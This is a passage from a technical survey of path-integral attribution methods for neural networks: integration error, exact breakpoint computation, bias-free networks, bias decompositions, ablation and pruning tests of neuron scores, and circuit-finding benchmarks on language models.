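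Layer integrated gradients is unaffected, since it follows a straight line from h = 0 to h = 1 and G is smooth there. Conductance can account for the jump by averaging the gradient of G along the straight line between the activations just before and just after it. For G = h², the jump then contributes 0.25, which added to the integral of 0.75 gives a total of 1. If the jump is inside G, however, both conductance and layer integrated gradients fail to account for it, just as IG does for inputs.

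## Exact integrals and bias terms from linear regions

Unless it stays on a kink, a straight path crosses a ReLU network's linear regions one after another, and the gradient is constant in each. The path integral is therefore a finite sum, which a program can compute without integration error. Let 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ = 1 be the two ends of the path and the moments between them when a ReLU switches, and let mᵣ be the midpoint between tᵣ₋₁ and tᵣ. Then

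IGᵢ = Σᵣ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(mᵣ)) · [γᵢ(tᵣ) − γᵢ(tᵣ₋₁)],

Condⱼ = Σᵣ ∂G/∂hⱼ(h(mᵣ)) · [hⱼ(tᵣ) − hⱼ(tᵣ₋₁)].

The example network switches at t = 1/2 and t = 2/3.

| Stretch of the path | Slope of G in h1 and in h2 | Change in h1 | Change in h2 | Added to h1's score | Added to h2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

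The sums are the conductances found earlier, 1/3 and 2/3, and the same calculation for IG gives x1 and x2 these scores too.

### Errors from evenly spaced steps

The finite-step formula of Shrikumar and colleagues also multiplies gradients by changes in activation, but its steps are evenly spaced, so a ReLU can switch in the middle of one. With 10 steps, the outer unit is off at t = 0.6 and on at t = 0.7. The formula applies the gradient at 0.7 to the whole step, although the unit is on for only a third of it. Four steps therefore contribute in full, and h1 and h2 change by 0.1 and 0.2 in each, so the scores are (0.4, 0.8) and their total is 1.2, compared with the exact total of 1. With 100 steps, 34 contribute, and the scores are (0.34, 0.68) with a total of 1.02.

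With only 3 steps, a point falls exactly on the switch at t = 2/3, and the formula gives (1/3, 2/3) with no error. More steps reduce the largest possible error, but the actual error can rise. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) bounds the error for m right-endpoint steps along a straight segment by the standard L‖Δ‖²/(2m), where Δ is the movement and L is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient. A ReLU network with a kink on the segment has no such constant. But each switch affects only one step, so the total error is at most 1/m times the sum of the jumps in the output's rate of change. Here the rate jumps from 0 to 3, so the bound is 0.3 for 10 steps and 0.03 for 100.

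Other rules choose or weight the points differently. The table gives the total of the IG scores for the example network.

| Rule | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left endpoints | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Right endpoints | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Trapezoid (average of left and right) | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature by default for integrated gradients and for conductance, with 50 steps for the latter. Its *Integrated Gradients* page describes the rule as the fastest to converge. The rule works very well for smooth functions because m points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. But a ReLU network's gradient jumps along the path, and in this example 50 Gauss–Legendre points are less accurate than 50 right endpoints.

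### What the completeness gap misses

Users usually choose the number of steps by checking the completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output. But the theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that equates this gap with the integration error concerns the integral summed over all features. If eᵢ is the error in feature i's score, the gap is |Σᵢ eᵢ|. In the example network both errors are positive, so the gap of 0.2 is their combined size. Errors of opposite sign cancel. Consider

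F(x1, x2) = ReLU(3·x1 − 2) − ReLU(3·x2 − 2)

on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The exact scores are (1, −1), and 10 right-endpoint steps give (1.2, −1.2). Both pairs sum to zero, the true change in output, so the gap is zero although each score is off by 20%.

Partial cancellation is just as misleading. If we add the cancelling pair of neurons with weights 30 and −30 to the example network, the pair's exact conductances are 10 and −10, but 10 steps give 12 and −12. The errors of 2 and −2 cancel, so the gap is still 0.2, a tenth of the error in either score.

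Some estimators have no gap by construction. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a language model's prediction to its layers, replaces the raw gradient sum with one that equals the change in output for any number of steps. Each layer's score is the whole change over one segment of the path, so the method loses nothing, because that change does not need to be divided further. A step contributes nothing if the output does not change across it. The output of F above stays at zero along the path, so the same rule would give both of its inputs 0 instead of 1 and −1, again with no gap.

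A better test compares the scores themselves at different step counts. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, reports the gap together with the correlation between the scores at m and 2m steps. Correlation misses an error that scales all the scores equally, which the gap can sometimes detect. But for F above, the scores are (1.2, −1.2) at 10 steps and (1.05, −1.05) at 20, which correlate perfectly, so both checks pass at 10 steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far each score is from its value at 512 steps, for 16,384 paths through an image classifier. At 64 steps, the differences were at least two orders of magnitude smaller than a typical path's contribution.

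### Finding the breakpoints

The exact sum requires the switching moments. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) find them with an algorithm called ExactLine, which goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Start with the whole line from baseline to input as a single piece.
2. At a weighted sum, transform the ends of each piece. No new breakpoints appear, because an affine map sends a straight piece to a straight piece.
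3. At a ReLU layer, take each neuron's pre-activation at the start and end of the piece, q and r. It changes at a constant rate in between, so it reaches zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the piece. If this fraction lies between 0 and 1, split the piece there.
4. Convert the fraction into a position on the original line, and continue with the next layer.

In the example network, the pre-activation of h2 rises from −1 to 1, so it reaches zero halfway, at t = 1/2. The outer unit's pre-activation rises from −1 to −1/2 on the first piece, so it does not reach zero there. On the second piece it rises from −1/2 to 1 and reaches zero a third of the way along, at t = 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

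A breakpoint can matter even if the output doesn't bend there. The function ReLU(3·x1 − 2) − ReLU(3·x2 − 2) is zero along the diagonal, but its gradient changes from (0, 0) to (3, −3) at t = 2/3. ExactLine finds this breakpoint because it splits the line wherever a ReLU switches.

With d neurons per layer, each ReLU layer can split a piece into at most d + 1 pieces, so l layers produce at most on the order of dˡ pieces. This bound is polynomial in width for a fixed depth but exponential in depth. In practice, most ReLUs don't change state along a given line, and the algorithm often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mainly because of their max-pooling layers. Each piece also needs its own gradient, so the exact sum required about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 gradients per image for three classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a dataset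 of small photographs.

Exact scores made it possible to measure the error of sampled IG for the first time. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the usual advice and added points until the scores approximately satisfied completeness. The mean relative error was still 25%, 24% and 45% on the three networks. This is strong evidence that cancellation occurs in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

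They then counted how many points each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact scores. Because a given number of points sometimes produced an accurate result by chance, they required the error to stay below 5% for up to five more points. They left out images that needed more than 1,000 points.

| Network | Exact sum | Left endpoints | Right endpoints | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
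| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

Sampling thus takes much less computation than the exact sum if an error of 5% is acceptable. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend computing exact scores on a test set to choose the number of points, then sampling with the trapezoid rule. They say their algorithm could also compute the conductance integral exactly. For conductance, only the switches in G separate the terms, because the formula uses only a neuron's total change between two such switches. Finding those switches still requires tracing the activations through H.

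Transformers have no exact sum of this kind, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on language models. The completeness gap levelled off at about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, while Qwen needed 1,000. These numbers are well above the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested, and the completeness gap is the only evidence for them.

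### Where to place the steps

Spacing the integration steps unevenly can reduce the error without the need to compute every breakpoint. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* notes that changing the speed along a fixed path leaves the exact integral the same, so any effect on the scores comes from numerical approximation. With uneven steps, each gradient must be multiplied by the length of its own step. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead averages IG over baselines along the path, which is equivalent to giving later gradients more weight. With evenly spread baselines, the example network's scores become 5/18 and 5/9. They sum to 5/6, the average change in output from those baselines, instead of 1.

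*Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) divides the path into intervals and takes smaller steps where the output changes more, although the error comes from changes in the gradient. In the last third of the example path, the output rises quickly but the gradient is constant, so a single point there would be enough. For ReLU(3·x1 − 2) − ReLU(3·x2 − 2), the output never changes, so it can't be used to locate the error. Walker and colleagues concentrate points where the output changes in their own method, but found that doing this made little difference to ordinary IG.

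*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates how fast the integrand changes. It averages this rate over 200 ImageNet images, chooses the points that minimize an error bound, and reuses them for about 40,000 other images. The rate of change is the right quantity to use, but each image has its own breakpoints, so a shared set of points can only suit the average image.

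### Networks without biases

For one class of networks, a single gradient is enough. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider ReLU networks without biases and a baseline of zero. The path is then γ(t) = t·x. Scaling the input by a positive t scales every pre-activation in the first layer by t, which leaves its sign unchanged. The activations therefore scale by t as well, and the same argument applies to each later layer. No ReLU switches after the start of the path, so the gradient is constant and

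IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x).

This is input × gradient, which fails for saturated units in general. Saturation happens only if a unit switches along the path, which is impossible here. The formula still requires the gradient to exist at x, because a pre-activation that is zero at the input is zero along the whole path. Hesse and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if F(tx) = tᵏF(x), then IG is input × gradient divided by k. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), k is 2 and the scores are (1/2, 1/2).

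The argument extends to hidden layers, where every activation grows in proportion to t, so h(t) is a straight line and the gradient of G is constant along it. Conductance, layer integrated gradients and gradient × activation therefore all give the same scores. These methods disagree in the example network because it has biases.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. In the table, "difference from IG" is the mean absolute relative difference between input × gradient and sampled IG.

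| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-5 accuracy without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Difference from IG with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference from IG without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.44 percentage points and made the two methods almost identical. The reduction in computation time matters most for methods that compute attributions at every training step, for example to discourage a model from using certain features. On a small medical dataset, Expected Gradients needed about 32 reference samples to match the results of the single-gradient method. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training ResNet-50 with 32 reference samples would take about 130 times as long.

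The method is limited because a network without biases always outputs zero for a zero input, and Hesse and colleagues advise checking whether a given model can do without biases. The method also fixes the baseline at zero, which tends to give low scores to features with values near zero, such as dark pixels.

### An impossibility result for input scores

Without biases, the example network would be ReLU(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(2·x2)). At (1, 1) it would output 3, and input × gradient would give scores of (1, 2). With biases, the scores are the same, but the output is 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) argue in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that scores for the inputs alone cannot account for such biases without giving up another desirable property.

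Weak dependence requires the scores to be constant within each linear region and to depend only on the slopes w and the constant b of the function w·x + b there. The gradient satisfies weak dependence. Completeness here is looser than the axiom of the same name. It requires only that some fixed rule, not necessarily a sum, recover the output from the scores and the input, or the change in output if the scores at the baseline are also given.

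For completeness in the usual sense, the conflict is immediate. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.9) lie in the same region of the example network, where F = x1 + 2·x2 − 2, but the outputs are 1 and 0.8. The same scores cannot sum to both. The looser version needs a longer proof:

1. Consider all piecewise-linear functions with the same regions. With D inputs, the function in one region has D slopes and one constant, so D + 1 parameters.
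2. Weak dependence makes the D scores a function of these D + 1 parameters. Two different sets of parameters, (w, b) and (w′, b′), must therefore give the same scores.
3. Completeness recovers the output from the scores and the input, so w·x + b = w′·x + b′ for every x in the region. This is possible only if w = w′ and b = b′, which contradicts step 2.
4. With a baseline in another region, the same reasoning applies to the change in output.

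Step 2 needs an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret do not state. The step is valid if the scores vary continuously with the parameters, because no continuous map from D + 1 dimensions to D is one-to-one. Without continuity, a rule can encode D + 1 real numbers in D without loss, for example by interleaving their digits. Assuming continuity excludes no method that anyone would use.

The gradients at the baseline and the input don't determine how much the output changes, even for a function of one variable. ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 1/2) both have slope 0 at the baseline 0 and slope 1 at x = 2, but the first rises by 1 and the second by 1.5. Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions to their theorem. Networks without biases are an exception because their constants are zero, and so are cases where the baseline and the input share a region, because the constants cancel.

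IG satisfies completeness, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which this reverses the ranking of two inputs, but their function is discontinuous, so no ReLU network computes it. A continuous function with the same effect is

F(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 + 3·ReLU(x1 − 1).

The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) lie in the same region, where the slopes in x1 and x2 are 4 and 3. With a zero baseline, IG gives (3, 4.5) at the first input and (13, 12) at the second. These scores are correct as shares of the output's change from the baseline. The slope in x1 is only 1 below x1 = 1, and this part covers two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret find such results counter-intuitive because the output is always more sensitive to x1 than to x2 in this region.

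### Credit for the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to give scores to the biases too. One can treat a bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases, so its output is the sum of each input times its derivative, and for a ReLU network

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂F/∂bₖ,

where k runs over the neurons. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradients and the bias terms together the full gradient. In the example network, h2 and the outer unit each have a bias of −1. At (1, 1), the output has slope 1 in both biases, so the decomposition is

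1 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 1.

The slopes (1, 2) and the bias terms (−1, −1) are the same throughout the region. At (1, 0.9) they give 1 + 1.8 − 1 − 1 = 0.8, which is again correct. The full gradient satisfies both properties because it contains more numbers than the network has inputs.

The decomposition explains the output itself, not a change from a baseline. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the first example of why a plain gradient fails, the full gradient gives the whole output of 1 to the outer constant and nothing to x. IG gives x the whole rise of 1 from its baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer the full gradient because it does not depend on a choice of baseline, but it cannot replace IG for a user who wants to know which input caused a change.

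For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a heatmap called FullGrad by taking absolute values, rescaling each layer's terms and adding them up. The heatmap no longer sums to the output. When they blackened the pixels FullGrad scored lowest in ImageNet photographs, the output changed less than with IG or three other methods. A version without absolute values worked better in a task that required telling positive from negative evidence.

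### Bias terms and conductances

Bias terms and conductances both assign numbers to hidden neurons, but they measure different things. The table compares them in the example network at (1, 1), treating the outer unit as its own layer.

| Neuron | Bias term | Gradient × activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Outer unit | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A bias term measures the effect of a neuron's constant at the actual input. If h2's bias were 0 instead of −1, the output would rise from 1 to 2. h1 has no bias, so its bias term is zero however much it contributes to the output. The conductance of h2 is positive because the rise in its activation along the path increases the output. Biases receive no conductance, but they affect the conductance of the units by determining when each one switches on and so how much its activation rises.

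The decomposition also explains why gradient × activation gives the hidden layer a total of 2 when the output is 1. The outer unit's bias term contributes the remaining −1. In a ReLU network, the gradient × activation scores of any layer and the bias terms of all later neurons add up to the output.

A bias term can belong to different neurons in equivalent networks, even when the networks' neurons correspond. The networks ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) are equivalent, and their outputs at (3, 1) both decompose as 3 − 1 − 1. But the bias term of −1 belongs to the outer unit in the first network and to the neuron on x1 in the second.

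Like the gradient, a bias term describes only the current region. At the input (0.8, 0.4), h2 and the outer unit are off, so all bias terms are zero. Yet changing h2's bias to 0 would raise its activation to 0.8 and the output from 0 to 0.6. Conductance can be nonzero for neurons that were active earlier on the path and have since switched off, but it is also zero for h2 here because h2 stays off from the baseline to this input.

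## Ablation and pruning tests of hidden-neuron scores

Conductance and layer integrated gradients satisfy completeness, while gradient × activation, internal influence and activation do not. Researchers usually use ablation to test whether satisfying completeness makes a method better at finding the neurons that matter in a trained network. They fix a neuron's activation at a reference value, such as zero, rerun the network, and compare the change in output with the neuron's score. The earliest experiments, from 2018 and 2022, are small and mostly concern image classifiers. Larger tests on language models followed in 2025 and 2026.

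### Removing one filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested Inception on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed each one separately, and measured how much the predicted label's score fell. They removed a filter by setting its bias to −∞, which keeps its ReLUs off. They repeated the procedure with the three simpler scores. They also ran a similar comparison on 100 sentences from film reviews, using a sentiment classifier with 256 filters. The table gives the correlation between each score and the effect of removal.

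| Score | Inception | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient × activation predicts the effects best on both networks, although it satisfies fewer axioms than conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this advantage as an artefact of the test. The test changes one filter while all the others keep their actual values, so the change in output is close to a discrete version of the gradient at the input, which is the gradient that gradient × activation uses.

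The same thing happens in the example network, F = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), where removing either neuron lowers the output by 1. Gradient × activation gives each neuron a score of 1, which matches this drop exactly, while conductance gives 1/3 and 2/3.

Two details of the experiment also put conductance at a disadvantage. First, removing a filter sets its activation to zero, which is also the baseline for gradient × activation, but conductance uses the filter's activation on a black image as its baseline. The two baselines differ whenever a filter's bias keeps it active on a black image. Second, multiplying every score by the same positive factor does not change the correlation, so conductance gains no advantage from having the correct total.

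In a second test, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance until Inception changed its prediction. On average, this took 3.7 of the 5,484 filters. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only five images. This is strong evidence against using internal influence to find filters whose removal changes the prediction. Dhamdhere and colleagues give no corresponding figures for gradient × activation, so the test does not settle whether conductance is better than the strongest of the simpler scores.

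### Choosing filters for a new classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues also ran a test without ablation. If a score identifies the filters that matter for a class, the activations of those filters should be enough to recognize the class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. For each label, they averaged the filter scores over 30 images and kept the highest-scoring filters. They then trained a linear classifier on only those filters' activations. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on about 20 further images per label, combined over the four sets.

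| Number of filters | Conductance | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.85% | 56.94% | 48.50% | 46.52% |
| 10 | 81.58% | 76.01% | 62.23% | 48.51% |
| 15 | 85.99% | 79.74% | 71.37% | 55.81% |
| 20 | 87.79% | 84.39% | 72.50% | 60.45% |

Conductance leads at every size, by 12 percentage points with five filters and by about 3 with twenty, but not in every set. For water vessels with 15 filters, internal influence reached 71.95% and conductance 70.73%, though the test set is so small that this gap probably amounts to a single image. This comparison favours conductance over gradient × activation, the reverse of the ablation result. But it measures how much information the filters carry about a class, which may include information that the original network does not use.

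### Why completeness and ablation disagree

The effect of an ablation is itself a path integral. Let h be the layer's actual activations and r the reference values. If the required derivatives exist, the effect of resetting neuron j alone is

G(h) − G(h with hⱼ = rⱼ) = ∫ ∂G/∂hⱼ(h₁, …, s, …, hₘ) ds, with s running from rⱼ to hⱼ.

Only neuron j changes along this path, while the other neurons keep their actual values. When the reference is zero, gradient × activation approximates the integral by using the slope at the end of the path for the whole path. Conductance and layer integrated gradients use slopes at points where the other neurons have changed too.

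Single-neuron ablation, treated as a scoring method, satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, NDP and Sensitivity(a) relative to G. It also meets the restated form of implementation invariance, because it depends only on the function G and the activations. It fails completeness, because each neuron has its own path and the integrals along these paths need not add up to the total change. In the example network they add up to 2 instead of 1, so any method that satisfies completeness must mispredict at least one of the two ablations. Comparing methods by how well they predict single ablations therefore cannot favor a method for satisfying completeness, since the ablation scores themselves violate it.

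People disagree about whether neuron scores should match ablation effects or satisfy completeness when they can't do both. In the comments on *Interpretability*, the Apollo Research essay, one reader argues that attributions don't need completeness and doubts that any sensible method can achieve it. The reply is that scores without a fixed total are not properly normalized and hardly count as attributions. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Ablation effects show what happens if a neuron fails, but dividing a change in output among neurons requires shares that add up to that change.

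Completeness constrains only the ablation of the whole layer. The table gives the error of three methods in the example network when the neurons are set to zero separately or together. The true effect of each ablation is 1.

| Method | Scores | Error for h1 alone | Error for h2 alone | Error for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
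| Conductance | (1/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average error is 1/3 for every method, so which method does best depends on which neurons are removed. No pair of scores could bring all three errors to zero, because each score would have to equal 1 and their sum would also have to equal 1.

### Removing several neurons at once

Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a classifier for handwritten digits. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image and reset them all to their values on that image. They measured error as the absolute difference between the change in output and the sum of the reset neurons' scores. This test uses the same reference point as conductance, which removes one of the disadvantages in the Inception experiment.

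| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Conductance does no better here than multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation, although the single-gradient method violates completeness in nonlinear networks. More steps did not reduce the error, so numerical integration is not the cause. DeepLIFT with its default rules was clearly the most accurate in the second layer, although it violates implementation invariance. Its advantage comes from the RevealCancel rule, which it applies to fully connected layers. Its developers added this rule for cases where both IG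 and the Rescale rule fail. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from the single-gradient method's good result, because saturation can make the method inaccurate in other networks.

Lundstrom and colleagues removed neurons from ResNet-152, a much deeper image classifier. They ranked the neurons of a layer by average conductance over the training images, then set a growing share of them to zero and tracked test accuracy. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, and removing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than random removal. In the dense layer just before the output, the order made little difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there, as one would expect in a classifier with 1,000 categories.

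Their next experiment supports this explanation. They averaged conductance over images of lemons only, and this ranking did matter in the dense layer, where removing the top neurons quickly reduced accuracy on lemons. Random removal left accuracy on lemons well below that of the median category, but removing the bottom neurons first left it above. In the convolutional layer, removing the bottom neurons first made the network very accurate on lemons but left accuracy on the median category lower than random removal did. That may partly reflect a tendency to classify every image as a lemon, since a network that did so would get every lemon right.

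Lundstrom and colleagues compared their patch score with ordinary conductance on a photograph of two traffic lights. The network's initial confidence was 0.9809. Removing the top 1% of neurons by conductance lowered it to 0.9391 and scattered the IG heatmap across the image. Removing the top 1% by the patch score for the right-hand light raised it to 0.9958 and moved the heatmap to the other light. Confidence stayed high until they had removed about half of the layer's neurons. The heatmap is weak evidence because both it and the ranking being tested come from IG, but the confidence values do not depend on IG. They suggest that the patch score found neurons tied to one light, and that the network could do without those neurons because the other light remained.

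All these pruning experiments compare conductance with random removal or with another score derived from IG. They show that conductance contains useful information about trained networks, but they cannot show that this is because of the axioms it satisfies.

### Path integrals in language models

Work on language models usually replaces the black image with a second prompt. In a common task, indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt describes Mary and John going somewhere and John giving something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. The counterfactual prompt changes the names. *Activation patching* runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the activation of one component, such as an attention head or a layer, with its activation from the counterfactual prompt. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect of this replacement without rerunning the model, by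 multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the same estimate to the connections between components.

A gradient near zero can hide an important component here too, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Two variants of EAP therefore average gradients along a path:

- **EAP-IG-inputs** moves the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, in a straight line between the two prompts. Its score is the mixture of average gradient and total change that can lose completeness.
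- **EAP-IG-activations** moves the activations of one layer at a time in a straight line, as in layer integrated gradients. With Z steps and L layers it needs about Z × L passes through the model, compared with Z for EAP-IG-inputs.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared the two variants with plain EAP on four language models and four kinds of task, using five steps. Each method ranks the connections, and the top-ranked ones form a circuit. To test a circuit C, one replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt. Its faithfulness is

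f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two competing answers, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. The benchmark computes f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. The table gives the area between this curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

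| Task and model | Plain EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
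| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science questions (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science questions (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Science questions (hard), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average, but its lead over plain EAP is small and depends on one row, IOI on Qwen. Without that row, the averages are 0.068 for plain EAP and 0.073 for EAP-IG-inputs. EAP-IG-activations, the variant closer to the axioms relative to G, is best or tied for best in seven of the eleven rows but does badly on science questions with Llama.

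IG's advantage is clearer when the methods score whole components instead of connections. With component scores, IG improved on the plain gradient in ten of the eleven cases, for example from 0.33 to 0.20 for IOI on Qwen. Circuits built from component scores are much worse overall, because including a component means including all its outgoing connections.

Exact activation patching was feasible only on the smaller models. On IOI, it was the best method for GPT-2, with a score of 0.02, but it scored 0.49 for Qwen, far worse than the gradient methods. Mueller and colleagues note that its long run time forced them to use fewer examples, and that it removes each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. As with groups of neurons, scores that perfectly predict the effect of each individual ablation can still produce a poor circuit.

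The benchmark also includes a small model trained to implement a known circuit, which allows a direct check of the rankings. Each method is scored by the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and exact patching 0.28. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, where the notable gains in finding circuits came from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

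The benchmark's table does not include conductance. Wu and colleagues measured circuit overlaps, which do not show whether conductance predicts interventions better than the mixture does.

### Scores for individual neurons and features

Arora and colleagues tested smaller units in Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons in its feed-forward layers and the features of sparse autoencoders. The task was subject–verb agreement, using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which need different verb forms. Their version of IG moves the activations in ten steps along a straight line from their values on the counterfactual prompt to their values on the original. Marks and colleagues introduced this method for sparse feature circuits, whose units are autoencoder features. Because the path starts at the features themselves, a jump in their activation function, as in JumpReLU, does not affect it.

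Arora and colleagues chose the highest-scoring units on 300 pairs of sentences as the circuit, then replaced all other units with their average activations on 40 new pairs. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also took the same measurement after removing the circuit instead. They call this second test completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

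With IG, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits to perform equally well. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP fixes certain factors, such as attention weights, at their values for the original prompt and differentiates the resulting simplified network. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. It beat IG in almost all settings, but not for features of the residual stream (the running sum that connects a transformer's layers).

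RelP is the second method, after DeepLIFT, that predicts ablations better than IG despite having weaker guarantees. Its scores depend on which factors one chooses to fix, so they are not implementation invariant. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP satisfies completeness, but their proof assumes a baseline of zero. When the baseline is a counterfactual prompt, the fixed factors are wrong at the baseline end of the path, and the scores may not add up to the true change. On the five Llama tasks in *MIB*, however, RelP's average of 0.08 only equals that of plain EAP, so its advantage may be specific to small units.

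The choice of method can also make little difference. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares RelP with IG on the neurons of Pythia-1B. The IG path again runs through the activations, in eight steps, with all other activations held at their values for the original prompt. The two methods agreed on 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. The circuit's overlap with the RelP ranking is less informative than its overlap with the IG ranking, because the search used RelP to select candidates before testing them by intervention.

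### Approximating the ablation directly

If the aim is to predict what patching one component would do, one can follow the path on which only that component moves. The integral then equals the patching effect, and the only error is numerical. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from this single-component change. Let δ be the change in the component's activation, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. The error of the plain gradient estimate is

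½ · δᵀHδ + a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ.

One extra backward pass computes the quadratic term, which is then added to the estimate. For large changes, the path is divided into K parts and each part is corrected separately, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². The curvature at the component itself cannot replace the curvature of the full network in this correction. Across three model families, the full network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, and a correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750%.

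On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-part correction reduced attribution patching's error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that IG would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size. In the hardest setting on smaller models, their method was more accurate than IG with less than a third of the computation. With equal computation, its error was 1.2 percentage points lower than IG's.

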